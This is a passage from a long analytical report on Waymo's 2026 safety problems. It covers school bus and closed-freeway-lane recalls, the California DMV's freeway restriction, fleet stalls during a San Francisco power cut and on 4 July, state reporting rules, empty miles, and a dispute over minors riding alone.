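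The broader definition is better for a safety duty, because a child in the road is in the same danger whatever made the car move. A remedy should therefore cover the whole service, including its remote agents. In early December, Waymo tested two cars around seven buses for four hours in a district parking lot. A test like this can train the software to recognise different patterns of lights, but it can't reproduce a street where other drivers are passing the bus. Three more violations followed before Christmas.

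A company could show that a remedy works by counting encounters, using the same calculation as for deaths per mile. Showing a violation rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters with active signals and no violations, and showing a rate below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If most of the thousands of weekly encounters Peña mentioned involve active signals, Waymo could collect that evidence within weeks or months. The count would have to come from the cars' own recordings, with an outsider checking a sample, because citations don't cover most of the country.

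An ordinary software release introduced the fault, so each later release would also need to pass the same tests before it reached the fleet.

Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March 2026. If the cameras in Austin worked as before, this is encouraging. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 10 more violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the violation on 25 March and the opening of the recall query, so a drop to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. But no outside body has confirmed the claim, and the improvement may have come from Waymo's later software rather than the update it filed as the remedy.

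NHTSA can demand a new or wider recall if it finds the remedy inadequate. Waymo favours discussing how recalls should work for software that keeps changing, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. Such a recall could stay open after every car has the update, until the company has reported an agreed number of encounters with stopped school buses without a violation.

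## Closed freeway lanes and the California order of November 2026

Waymo tried twice in 2026 to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. Its cars entered closed lanes again after each attempt, and in November the California DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

### Thirteen entries in the spring

Waymo opened its freeway service in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into a freeway work zone. Five more entries followed on 19 April. The closures were planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about them before the cars set out. Waymo's Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved its awareness of and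 response to closures.

Despite this first fix, Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction seven times on 18 May. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again. Waymo's Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. Waymo gives this account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, all able to drive on freeways without a person inside. Waymo says the committee also considered "other events" but doesn't describe them, so the count of thirteen entries is a minimum.

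A passenger described one such ride to CBS News for *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were travelling from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when their car sped up in a construction zone, with police chasing it. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood. It is unclear whether this was one of the seven entries on 18 May, but the acceleration fits the defect described in the recall report: a car may enter a work zone and drive through it "at speed".

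Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two dates. Because the cars share their software, if one enters a closed lane, the next is likely to do the same. If all the entries on each date were at one site, closing that road to the fleet after the first entry would have prevented ten of the 13. A fleet operator can close a road to its cars within minutes, but only if it notices the first entry.

### Why the two causes need different remedies

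Waymo attributes the defect to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards" and to failing to recognise the construction zone.

A car that doesn't detect the zone treats the closed lane as open. Even if its planner ranks staying out of closed lanes above everything except avoiding a collision, the rule never applies because the planner has no record of the closure. The remedy is to detect cones and signs better, or to send the car information about the closure in advance.

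A car that recognises the zone and enters anyway needs a change to its planner. In the earlier example of a queue beside a coned-off lane, a planner that added up penalties drove through the cones to avoid a delay. Waymo doesn't say which hazards its cars were avoiding, but better cameras wouldn't have changed the choice. The planner also shouldn't rank staying out of closed lanes above everything else, because if a truck ahead stops suddenly, swerving into an empty closed lane may be the safest option. It has to distinguish an emergency from an inconvenient merge.

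Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 closures. The cars fail to recognise 100 of them and enter them all. They recognise the other 900 but still enter 10 percent of those because their priorities are wrong, which adds 90 entries for a total of 190. Correcting only the priorities would leave the 100 entries from missed closures. Perfecting only recognition would also leave 100, because the cars would recognise all 1,000 closures and still enter 10 percent of them. Either fix alone would remove slightly less than half of the entries.

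Waymo attributes the six Phoenix entries to a failure to recognise the closure signs. For the seven in the Bay Area it gives the causes as "and/or", so outsiders can't tell how many came from each. Its June remedy addressed both:

| Change | If the car doesn't recognise the zone | If the car recognises it but would enter |
|---|---|---|
| Better recognition of work zones | Helps | Doesn't help |
| Higher priority for work zones | Doesn't help | Helps |
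| Better information about planned closures | Helps if the closure is on the list | Helps if the route avoids the road |
| Lower speed in a suspected work zone | Helps once the car suspects it | Helps |

The speed reduction is a sensible backup because it still helps if a car enters a closed lane. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 60 metres to stop from 65 mph but about 9 metres from 25 mph. A car that has missed the cones may still detect a worker, and at the lower speed it has a much better chance of stopping in time.

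Waymo also expanded what remote assistance can do for a car that has entered a work zone. Leaving a work zone safely can be harder than avoiding one, because the car may have to stop near moving construction vehicles or merge from behind a line of cones into fast traffic. The car also has to recognise that it is in a work zone before it can ask for help.

### Back on the freeway in two weeks

Waymo reported the defect on 12 June. The remedy was then still under development, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). The company began installing the new software on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June. All its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

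In the amended recall report of 2 July, Waymo describes the changes but gives no test results. It doesn't state how many closures the new software had handled correctly, on the road or in simulation, before passengers rode on freeways again. Federal rules don't require that evidence in a recall report. Without it, nobody outside the company could judge whether the nine days between the first installation and the first return to freeways were enough.

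Waymo then expanded the service to freeways in Austin in September. Its cars had eight closed-lane incidents from 1 October to 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers (2026) describes in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

That is 11 events in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. Although the totals are similar, the June remedy may have reduced the rate of entries per mile while still leaving too many. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and hasn't published its freeway mileage for the two periods. If its cars drove three times as far on freeways in the autumn, the rate per mile fell by more than 70 percent.

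It would also help to know whether there were any entries in the 14 weeks between 25 June and 1 October. If there were none, a later software release or a new kind of road layout may have caused the autumn events, which would call for better checks on each release. If entries continued throughout, the June remedy was probably incomplete from the start and would need to be improved.

### The traffic break on Interstate 280

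On 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them, for example to let someone clear debris from the road ahead. According to Rivers, the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

The closure consisted of moving police vehicles, so a system that checks for cones and signs would find none. The planner may have treated the vehicles as slow traffic with free space beside it. Waymo's June update had improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles, but only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone, so the improvement might not have applied on an ordinary stretch of freeway.

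Reports differ on when three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* and SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* give the date as 5 November. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, published on 17 November, places it "last week", which would fit the three events on 9 November.

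The evidence favours 5 November for the Burlingame entry. Rivers also puts the entry one day before the traffic break, and the recall's count of eight incidents up to 6 November could include it. KQED places the traffic break in the same week as the entry, but two other outlets date the break to 6 November, so KQED's "last week" is probably imprecise. If 5 November is right, the three events on 9 November were additional, and Waymo's cars were still entering closed lanes four days after the Burlingame entry and two days before the DMV acted.

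In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the seven entries into closed lanes in the Bay Area. But its cars were still on freeways on 9 November, after at least eight incidents in the previous six weeks. One explanation is that the later incidents were more spread out, so no single night looked as alarming as 18 May. A limit on total incidents over several weeks would have revealed the pattern earlier.

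### The order and the nationwide pause

The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit on 11 November and made it public on 17 November. The order bars driverless operation and driverless testing on all California freeways. Waymo may still test on freeways with a trained specialist behind the wheel, and its service on surface streets continues.

DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED that the danger came from repeated incursions into zones where workers, vehicles and equipment were present. He also said that the November incidents followed restrictions and corrective actions after 18 May. The DMV was therefore reacting to the failure of those measures as well as to the incidents.

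The order applies only in California, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these three markets, along with Los Angeles and the Bay Area, as the only ones where Waymo had used freeways. The wider pause makes sense because the same software drives the cars in all five markets, and closed lanes are just as dangerous outside California.

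Waymo filed a new recall, numbered 26E086, on 19 November. It covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet, and includes both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, while the June recall covered only the fifth. The defect is also broader than the June one, which concerned construction zones. The new recall is for cars that may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). That description would also cover a lane that police have closed after a crash.

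Waymo called the filing one of the "standard steps" in its approach to safety, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Recalls are routine for robotaxi companies, but a second recall within six months for much the same behaviour is less reassuring, because it means the first remedy worked less well than the company's own tests had indicated. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on the new remedy, and keeping the cars off freeways was the only protection in place.

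### A hidden police officer and a flooded road

On the same day, Waymo filed recall 26E087 for the same 4,488 vehicles, following a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that the Waymo stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward. It collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

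The car recognized the instruction but did not keep following it when the officer disappeared from view. Uber's software had a related fault in 2018, when it discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it reclassified her. An instruction to stop should stay in force until the officer changes it. But the officer might leave without giving another signal, so the car needs a way to tell when the instruction has ended. It could ask a remote agent, although the agent would have the same blocked view.

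Waymo began sending an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November. The recall became public after every car had the fix and more than six months after the crash. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay to discussions between NHTSA and Waymo about how robotaxis should handle manual traffic control.

The flooded-road recall of May 2026 covered 3,791 vehicles. It followed an incident on 20 April in San Antonio, Texas, according to Engadget. An empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Its perception had worked, so the fault was in its response. Waymo told NHTSA that it had changed its maps and weather restrictions the same day to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood.

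This was a quick way to reduce the risk, but it relied on predicting where water would collect. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, CBS News reports. That suggests the first restrictions weren't enough. NHTSA had accepted them only as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report describing the final one.

### What the DMV can require before a launch

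The DMV's powers over Waymo come from rules it adopted on 28 April 2026. The older rules had the same testing and deployment permits but didn't require a company to drive a set distance before moving from one permit to the next, according to the California State Assembly. The new rules require at least 50,000 miles at each stage for ordinary cars, 500,000 for heavy trucks, and 10,000 for vehicles slower than 25 mph.

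Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a company that already has a deployment permit needs the DMV's approval before it makes certain changes. These include using a new type of road or a new area, raising the maximum speed by more than 15 mph, adding a vehicle model, changing the hours of service, and removing a restriction from the original approval. The company has to submit an updated safety case and complete at least 25,000 test miles, with or without a safety driver. A company operating ordinary cars would have to do both to add freeways today. Waymo started its freeway service before the rules took effect.

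A test of 25,000 miles probably wouldn't have revealed Waymo's problem. Suppose the fleet drove 500,000 freeway miles a week in the autumn. Eleven events in 40 days would then be one for every 260,000 miles or so. If the events occurred independently, the chance of seeing at least one in 25,000 miles would be

1 − e^(−25,000/260,000) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. The true mileage may be quite different, but the requirement is far too small to find faults this rare. A test that deliberately sent cars past several hundred closures would reveal much more in a fraction of the distance.

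New software isn't on the list of changes that need DMV approval, so a company can change how its cars treat closed lanes without applying, as long as it doesn't also change where, when or how fast they drive. Reviewing every release would probably be impractical, because companies update their software often and some updates fix urgent faults. The DMV could instead ask for evidence on the behaviour that led to a recall when a company returns to that type of road.

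### Restricting a permit that already exists

The April rules also let the DMV restrict a permit without suspending it, as it did with Waymo's. The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice, but a restriction can take effect immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard".

The company can request a hearing within five days, and the DMV must hold one within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. A DMV officer or the department's director conducts the hearing, so the agency that issued the order also hears the first challenge to it. The process is quick, but it may not satisfy a company that disputes the DMV's evidence.

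The company can also ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it has corrected the problem. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules don't specify how much data is enough. According to CBS News, the DMV wants evidence that Waymo's cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway situations". The last phrase is so broad that it gives Waymo little idea of when it will have done enough.

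The DMV may also immediately suspend vehicles that are under an open federal recall of their driving system, a stronger power that it hasn't used against Waymo's city service. Recall 26E086 has no remedy yet, so this power could cover every driverless Waymo in the state. Using it would stop trips on ordinary streets because of a fault that occurs on freeways. It would also give companies a reason to delay filing recalls, since each filing would put their whole service at risk.

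### Was the hazard imminent?

Waymo's main defence is that none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury, and no published account contradicts this. But 11 events are too few to show that such entries are safe. By the same calculation as for the school buses, they rule out only a collision chance above about 24 percent per entry. The evidence is even weaker than this suggests because the events weren't fully independent. For example, three cars that enter the same closure one after another pass the same crew in the same place.

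At the autumn's pace, the fleet would have about 100 such events a year. If one in 100 led to a car hitting a worker, about one worker would be hit each year, compared with one every ten years if the chance were one in 1,000. Nobody knows the real chance, which would depend heavily on how well the cars detect people after missing the cones. Waymo's whole crash record includes only about three crashes with serious injury or death, so one more a year would add noticeably to it.

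A comparison with human drivers could help Waymo's case. People also drive into closed lanes when they are drunk, distracted or confused by the signs. Police would record few of these entries unless they led to a crash, so a reliable human rate would be hard to get. Waymo's rate might be lower, but its entries have a common cause that one company can correct, and its cars can use other roads until it does.

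The restriction also has drawbacks. Trips that avoid freeways take longer, and some passengers will drive themselves instead. Robotaxis also meet more pedestrians and junctions on surface streets than on freeways. These drawbacks are a good reason to lift the order promptly once Waymo has a working remedy, but they are modest compared with those of shutting down the whole service.

"Imminent" was a reasonable description of the danger on 11 November, even though nobody had yet been hurt. The cars had kept entering closed lanes after a recall meant to stop them, and the next entry could have happened that night. The people most at risk were working on foot and relied on drivers to stay outside the cones. Waiting 30 days for an ordinary restriction would have allowed about eight more events at the recent rate.

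The DMV could have chosen a narrower order, such as barring Waymo from freeways with planned closures. That would have required accurate, current lists of closures, and it wouldn't have covered a traffic break or a lane closed after a crash. A complete freeway restriction was simpler to enforce while Waymo still had no remedy.

Waymo's tests with specialists could supply the evidence for lifting the order. The company could report how many closures its test cars passed, how often a specialist had to intervene, and what the software would have done without the intervention. If the test cars passed 500 closures a night, they would need about 60 nights without an attempted entry to show a rate below one attempt per 10,000 closures. The tests should include heavy traffic and sudden hazards beside the cones. In light traffic, entering a closed lane offers little advantage, so a car that recognises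 the closure could stay out even if its planner still has the wrong priorities. A clean record in those conditions would mostly be evidence of good perception.

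## Blocked streets, empty miles and children riding alone in California

The California DMV restricted Waymo's freeway service because its cars might have hit a road worker. San Francisco officials have complained for longer about robotaxis that stop in the street and stay there. Crash records rarely include these stops, the miles robotaxis drive empty, or the rides children take alone.

### Stopped cars in 2022 and 2023

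In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to offer commercial service throughout the city. Its letter, which the California State Assembly quotes, cited 911 calls about driverless cars that had blocked traffic or driven erratically. The unplanned stops lasted from minutes to hours. SFCTA thought the calls covered only a fraction of the stops, since many happened late at night and few people would think to call 911 about a stationary car.

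The reported stops were concentrated downtown, at intersections and on streets with buses or bike routes. Many were on the 12 percent of streets that account for more than 68 percent of the city's severe and fatal injury crashes. This may partly reflect where the cars drove and where someone was awake to report them. The fire department's 74 reports of interference, which Koopman and Widen cite, can't be turned into a rate either without the number of miles driven. They still matter because a fire crew working around a stopped car loses time.

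### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some Waymo cars stopped in front of intersections with their hazard lights on, and others stopped in the middle, so drivers had to swerve around them.

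According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo counts 62 retrievals by its own crews or tow trucks, plus two cars that first responders moved.

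City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets.

SFCTA and KQED both report that more than 1,500 cars stalled, but the State Assembly's paper counts 1,593 *stops* of two minutes or more. The Assembly's version is more plausible, because Fortune describes a local fleet of hundreds of cars, many of which could have stopped more than once. Together, the stops lasted at least 53 hours. The true total was probably much higher, but Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic. In January it had also refused to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

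### One cautious rule in several hundred cars

Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as human drivers learn to do, but a car may request confirmation from remote assistance that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the power cut, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog left them waiting in the road.

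The check only briefly delays a single car at a broken light, but it can stall a large fleet. Suppose, for illustration, that 700 robotaxis are driving among dark signals and 20 agents are available to help. Each request takes an agent one minute, and each car drives for 10 minutes between requests. A single car would be stopped for one minute in every 11. But 700 cars would send about 64 requests a minute if no car had to wait for an agent, and the agents can answer only 20.

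The number of waiting cars therefore grows until the cars still moving send only 20 questions a minute. Each moving car sends one question every 10 minutes, so this happens when 200 cars are moving and 500 are stopped. A stopped car then waits 500 / 20 = 25 minutes. If the cars sent questions a fifth as often, agents would need to answer only about 14 a minute, and nearly all the cars could keep moving. Hiring enough agents to answer 64 questions a minute would also work, but most of them would be idle on an ordinary day.

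Stopped cars can make the delay worse by blocking each other. Even after an agent answers a car's request, the car can't move if the robotaxi in front is still waiting for an answer. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that agents may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the software treats every car as independent. He also suspects that companies in general are bad at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since introduced a form of triage.

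Supervisor Bilal Mahmood was troubled that some of the agents work in the Philippines. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the stoppage. He is probably right if the backlog was the main cause, because an agent in San Francisco would have faced the same queue. Jain also said that Waymo adjusts the supply of agents to demand, but it evidently didn't do so fast enough that evening.

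Waymo's remedy is to notify the cars when an area has lost power, so they can cross dark intersections with fewer requests for confirmation. This addresses the cause of the backlog but removes a safety check when traffic is most confused. Waymo says the 7,000 crossings passed without incident. Even if the crossings were independent, that record would rule out only a rate above about one incident in 2,300 crossings. An agent had also confirmed some of them, so the record is weaker evidence about cars that cross without confirmation.

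Smith also questions whether a car is really at Level 4 if it pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't and waits there for help. He thinks Level 3 is arguably the better description. He wants the SAE definition to set a minimum standard for a minimal risk condition, so that a company couldn't count every stop as safe.

### Fireworks and a line of waiting cars

On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked parking for hours. Some of the cars ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Entrepreneur reports that some people were stuck behind robotaxis for more than three hours.

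A disabled Waymo stopped at Lake and Arguello streets, and other Waymos lined up behind it instead of driving around it. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that traffic backed up into the Presidio, a large park, until drivers realized the robotaxis weren't moving and overtook them one by one.

Waiting behind a stopped car is usually sensible, because it may be in a queue and overtaking means entering another lane. The human drivers also waited at first, then changed their minds. Waymo could in principle do better, since it can find out which of its cars have broken down and tell the others to go around them. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion" and hasn't explained why its cars stayed in line. Sam Gebler, the president of the firefighters' union, says he has seen this before, and that if the first car in a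 line can't handle a situation, the cars behind it get stuck too.

Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that companies should have to prove they can handle large crowds and changing traffic patterns before they deploy. Waymo answered that it had successfully served the NBA All-Star Weekend and World Cup matches. Those successes are relevant, but the Fourth of July, like those events, comes on a known date. Power cuts can happen without warning, so a company would have to prepare for them with drills and simulations.

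A single car can also do serious harm. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance responding to a mass shooting. NHTSA warned in July that it had found a pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders (Tsipursky, 2026, *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*). In a letter that month, quoted in Entrepreneur, federal officials rejected the usual excuse, writing that "[e]mergency scenes are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'".

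### What AB 1777 requires

California passed AB 1777 in 2024, after complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. The law requires companies to be able to immobilise a car remotely, and it lets emergency officials move the car themselves or have it moved. Some cars must also have a two-way voice link for first responders.

The duties that matter most in a stoppage took effect on 1 July 2026, three days before the fireworks. A company must answer an emergency official within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must have "situational awareness" of the car, so a call centre that only takes messages wouldn't comply. The electronic boundary around an incident also keeps more robotaxis from entering, and the California DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose cars cross it.

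These rules would have helped on 20 December, but probably not enough. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief in San Francisco's fire department, told the supervisors that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled vehicle even when they answer firefighters' calls. The boundary rule has a similar limit, because a company meets the two-minute deadline by directing its cars to leave, even if some can't. A car with a flat battery would be stuck, and a car surrounded by traffic lights that are out might need remote help at each one on its way out.

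A boundary works best if officials issue it early, while few cars are inside, and it has to reach the software quickly. In March, the fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to connect their "avoid the area" notices directly to its software, but Waymo's Sam Cooper said he couldn't commit to that at the hearing. The law now requires Waymo to act on formal boundary messages, but the city may send ordinary notices far more often.

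### What the state's reports count

Before April 2026, the DMV collected reports of "disengagements", in which the automated driving mode failed or safety required someone to switch it off. Companies had to report these only for cars under a testing permit, so Waymo's paid service was exempt. The reports also missed cars that blocked streets with their driving system still on. A robotaxi waiting in an intersection for an agent's answer could block a fire engine for half an hour without disengaging. The State Assembly notes that the DMV knew of such stops only from social media and the news.

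The new rules replace these reports with others, including one for each immobilisation. Companies with either kind of permit must report how many minutes the car stood in the lane, the speed limit there and what staff tried before somebody retrieved or drove it. They must also say whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, interfered with an emergency scene or stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's cars were immobilised at once. The last item is useful because separate reports can make a fleet-wide fault look like unrelated breakdowns.

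But a stop counts as an immobilisation only if it ends with a person retrieving or driving the car, which leaves out most of the stops during the power cut. The 63 known retrievals are about 4 percent of the 1,593 long stops. If the other cars moved on after an agent answered, their stops wouldn't count, even if they lasted 50 minutes or held up an ambulance.

A better measure would be the total time that a fleet's cars spend improperly stopped in traffic lanes, with a separate count of delays to emergency vehicles. Waymo already measures such stops for its release criteria, so it should have most of the data. Setting the threshold for an improper stop is harder, because a robotaxi waiting at a red light or in an ordinary jam isn't obstructing anyone. Two minutes, the threshold used in the figure for the power cut, would be a reasonable start.

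### A notice without a fine

A robotaxi can also obstruct traffic by breaking the rules. Officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could do little about it, because California's notices of noncompliance weren't yet available.

The State Assembly's paper says officers could issue them from 1 January 2026, but the correct date appears to be 1 July. The law blog Inside Global Tech gives the July date, and so does *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, a Los Angeles Times report based on DMV statements.

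The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the driving put others in clear danger. The DMV can then ask for video and records of the car's speed, braking and steering, which are better evidence than an officer usually has against a human driver.

The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver pays a fine and can lose their licence after enough violations. The DMV says it will review each notice, decide what the company has to correct, and restrict or suspend its permit if the problem continues. This could work better than a fine, which would have little effect on a company the size of Waymo, but it depends on the DMV noticing repeated violations.

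The police don't have to send the DMV a copy of each notice, so the agency relies on the company to report its own violations. This is a strange gap to leave after Cruise gave an incomplete account of how its car had dragged a pedestrian, and sending copies automatically would easily close it. The number of violations reported will also depend on how many officers bother to write a notice that carries no fine.

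### Nearly half the miles carry nobody

According to the State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. Its cars drove the other 29.2 million miles, or 47 percent, without passengers. Hubbard's figure for 2026 is also nearly half, so growth doesn't seem to have solved the problem of empty miles.

A robotaxi has to drive empty to reach its next passenger and to return to a depot for charging and cleaning. Human ride-hailing drivers also travel empty between fares, but their time is worth money, so they have a reason to park and wait when business is slow. A robotaxi costs little to keep moving, so its operator may prefer to keep it circling near likely customers. A fair comparison of empty miles that counts a robotaxi's trip from its depot would also count a driver's trip from home.

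Whether the empty miles add traffic depends on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. Waymo drives about 190 miles for every 100 with a passenger. The table compares that with the driving required for different kinds of trips. The share for ride-hailing is an assumption, and the private-car rows don't include driving around to find parking.

| What 100 miles with a passenger replace | Miles no longer driven | Change in total miles |
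|---|---|---|
| A parent driving a child somewhere and returning alone | 200 | −10 |
| Human ride-hailing that is one third empty | 150 | +40 |
| A private car driven by the traveller | 100 | +90 |
| A bus ride, a walk or no trip at all | 0 | +190 |

Replacing a ride-hailing trip adds no miles only if the human drivers would have driven empty just as often as Waymo's cars do. Replacing a bus trip is the worst case because the bus still runs without the passenger. The public transport agency also loses a fare, and if enough riders leave, it may cut the service for those who remain. On 4 July the effect on public transport was more direct, when the jam trapped the city's Muni shuttles.

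How much congestion robotaxis cause depends partly on where and when they drive. An empty one on a residential street at 3 a.m. delays nobody, but one circling a downtown block at 5 p.m. may hold up a full bus. The DMV's new rules require companies to report their total mileage, but a statewide total doesn't show where or when the miles were driven. To estimate the effect on congestion, a city would need the empty miles by street and hour, along with a survey of how passengers traveled before robotaxis.

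Hector Castellanos, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told Axios that robotaxis should make up no more than 5 percent of the state's ride-hailing vehicles. That cap would limit total robotaxi traffic and protect drivers' jobs, but it could increase the share of empty miles, since a smaller fleet has to travel farther to each pick-up. A charge for empty miles at busy times would address traffic more directly. Shared rides would also help. The state now lets public agencies and universities run driverless transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds, which could carry many more people per mile than a taxi.

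### Booking a ride and taking one

Robotaxis could reduce traffic when they replace a parent's round trip to drive a child, but California may not allow the child to ride alone. The CPUC's permit conditions cover passenger care, which the DMV's driving rules mostly don't. A company needs a passenger safety plan, and CPUC (2026) lists an updated plan from Waymo that accompanied the company's expansion into more of California. Waymo later added information about how it keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and protects riders when service breaks down.

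On 27 March 2026, branches of the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which represents some ride-hailing drivers, filed a complaint alleging that Waymo was carrying unaccompanied minors. They want fines, extra conditions and the suspension of Waymo's permit. Waymo admits that minors have used its cars alone but says this broke no law, according to the CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026).

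Waymo and the union dispute the meaning of "chartered" in a 2020 CPUC decision, which requires companies to ensure that their service is available only "to be chartered by adults 18 years and older". Waymo reads this as a rule about who books the car, so a parent may order a ride for a child, while the union reads it as a ban on carrying children alone. Piedmont Exedra's *Complaint says Waymo violated state permit by transporting unaccompanied minors* (2026) quotes a rule that matches the union's reading, that no one under 18 may travel unaccompanied.

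Waymo has the better argument on the word "chartered", but its position is awkward because its own safety plan describes how it prevents such rides. A company may forbid more than the law does, but if the CPUC accepts Waymo's reading, the rule would protect a child who borrows a parent's phone but not one whose parent pays for the same trip.

Waymo also argues that human ride-hailing drivers carry minors against CPUC rules too, so the union has "unclean hands", meaning that it can't complain about something it does itself. That may weaken the union's claim of unfair competition, but it is irrelevant to whether the rides are safe.

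Unlike a car with a human driver, a robotaxi has no driver to ask a rider's age or decide how to help a child who is alone. SEIU's *Appendix to Complaint* (2026) includes the plans Uber and Lyft gave the CPUC in 2016. Both companies required account holders to be 18 and told drivers they could ask a young-looking rider's age and cancel the trip. Uber opposed checking identity documents on every ride, partly because many adults have none. It also said that a driver who finds a child waiting in a dangerous area late at night may reasonably decide to take the child home and report the trip afterwards.

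A robotaxi company has to make that decision in advance or leave it to remote staff. A strict age check at the car door would keep children from riding alone but could leave a child on the pavement at midnight. A better procedure would let staff speak to the child, contact the parent and finish the trip if that was the safest option, then block the account if a child rode alone again.

The complaint was still pending under the timetable the CPUC set in August. That timetable allowed for a hearing on 19 November, with final briefs due on 23 December and a decision within 60 days after that, by late February 2027. The CPUC will also consider whether the union has the right to bring the case. Waymo has moved to dismiss the complaint, and SEIU has opposed the motion.

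A complaint can punish past violations but can't produce new rules for the industry. In a separate proceeding, the CPUC is considering what extra qualifications, reports and safety procedures it should require of companies that carry unaccompanied minors. That question is more useful than what "chartered" means, because a 16-year-old riding home from practice and a six-year-old who can't read the screen need different protection.

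### Alone in the car

Adult passengers can need help too. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes a passenger who was helpless and in grave danger while vandals attacked a Waymo. A robotaxi ought to stop for people in its path, which makes it easy to trap. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods.

A human driver facing threatening people might back away, sound the horn or edge forward. Software could do some of this, but a rule that lets the car push through is dangerous if the software misclassifies a protest or a group of children as an attack. Reversing away and calling the police would usually be safer. Someone at the company also has to tell the passenger whether to stay inside, and the passenger's call can't wait behind routine requests from several hundred cars that need help with traffic lights.

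The riders Deng and He interviewed in China wanted explanations and emergency support during the ride. Some also felt safer without a driver because there was less risk of conflict. A fair account of harassment would include this benefit, since riders in a driverless car can't be assaulted by a driver or argue with one. But all 18 interviewees were between 19 and 29, so the study provides little evidence about what children or frail older people need.

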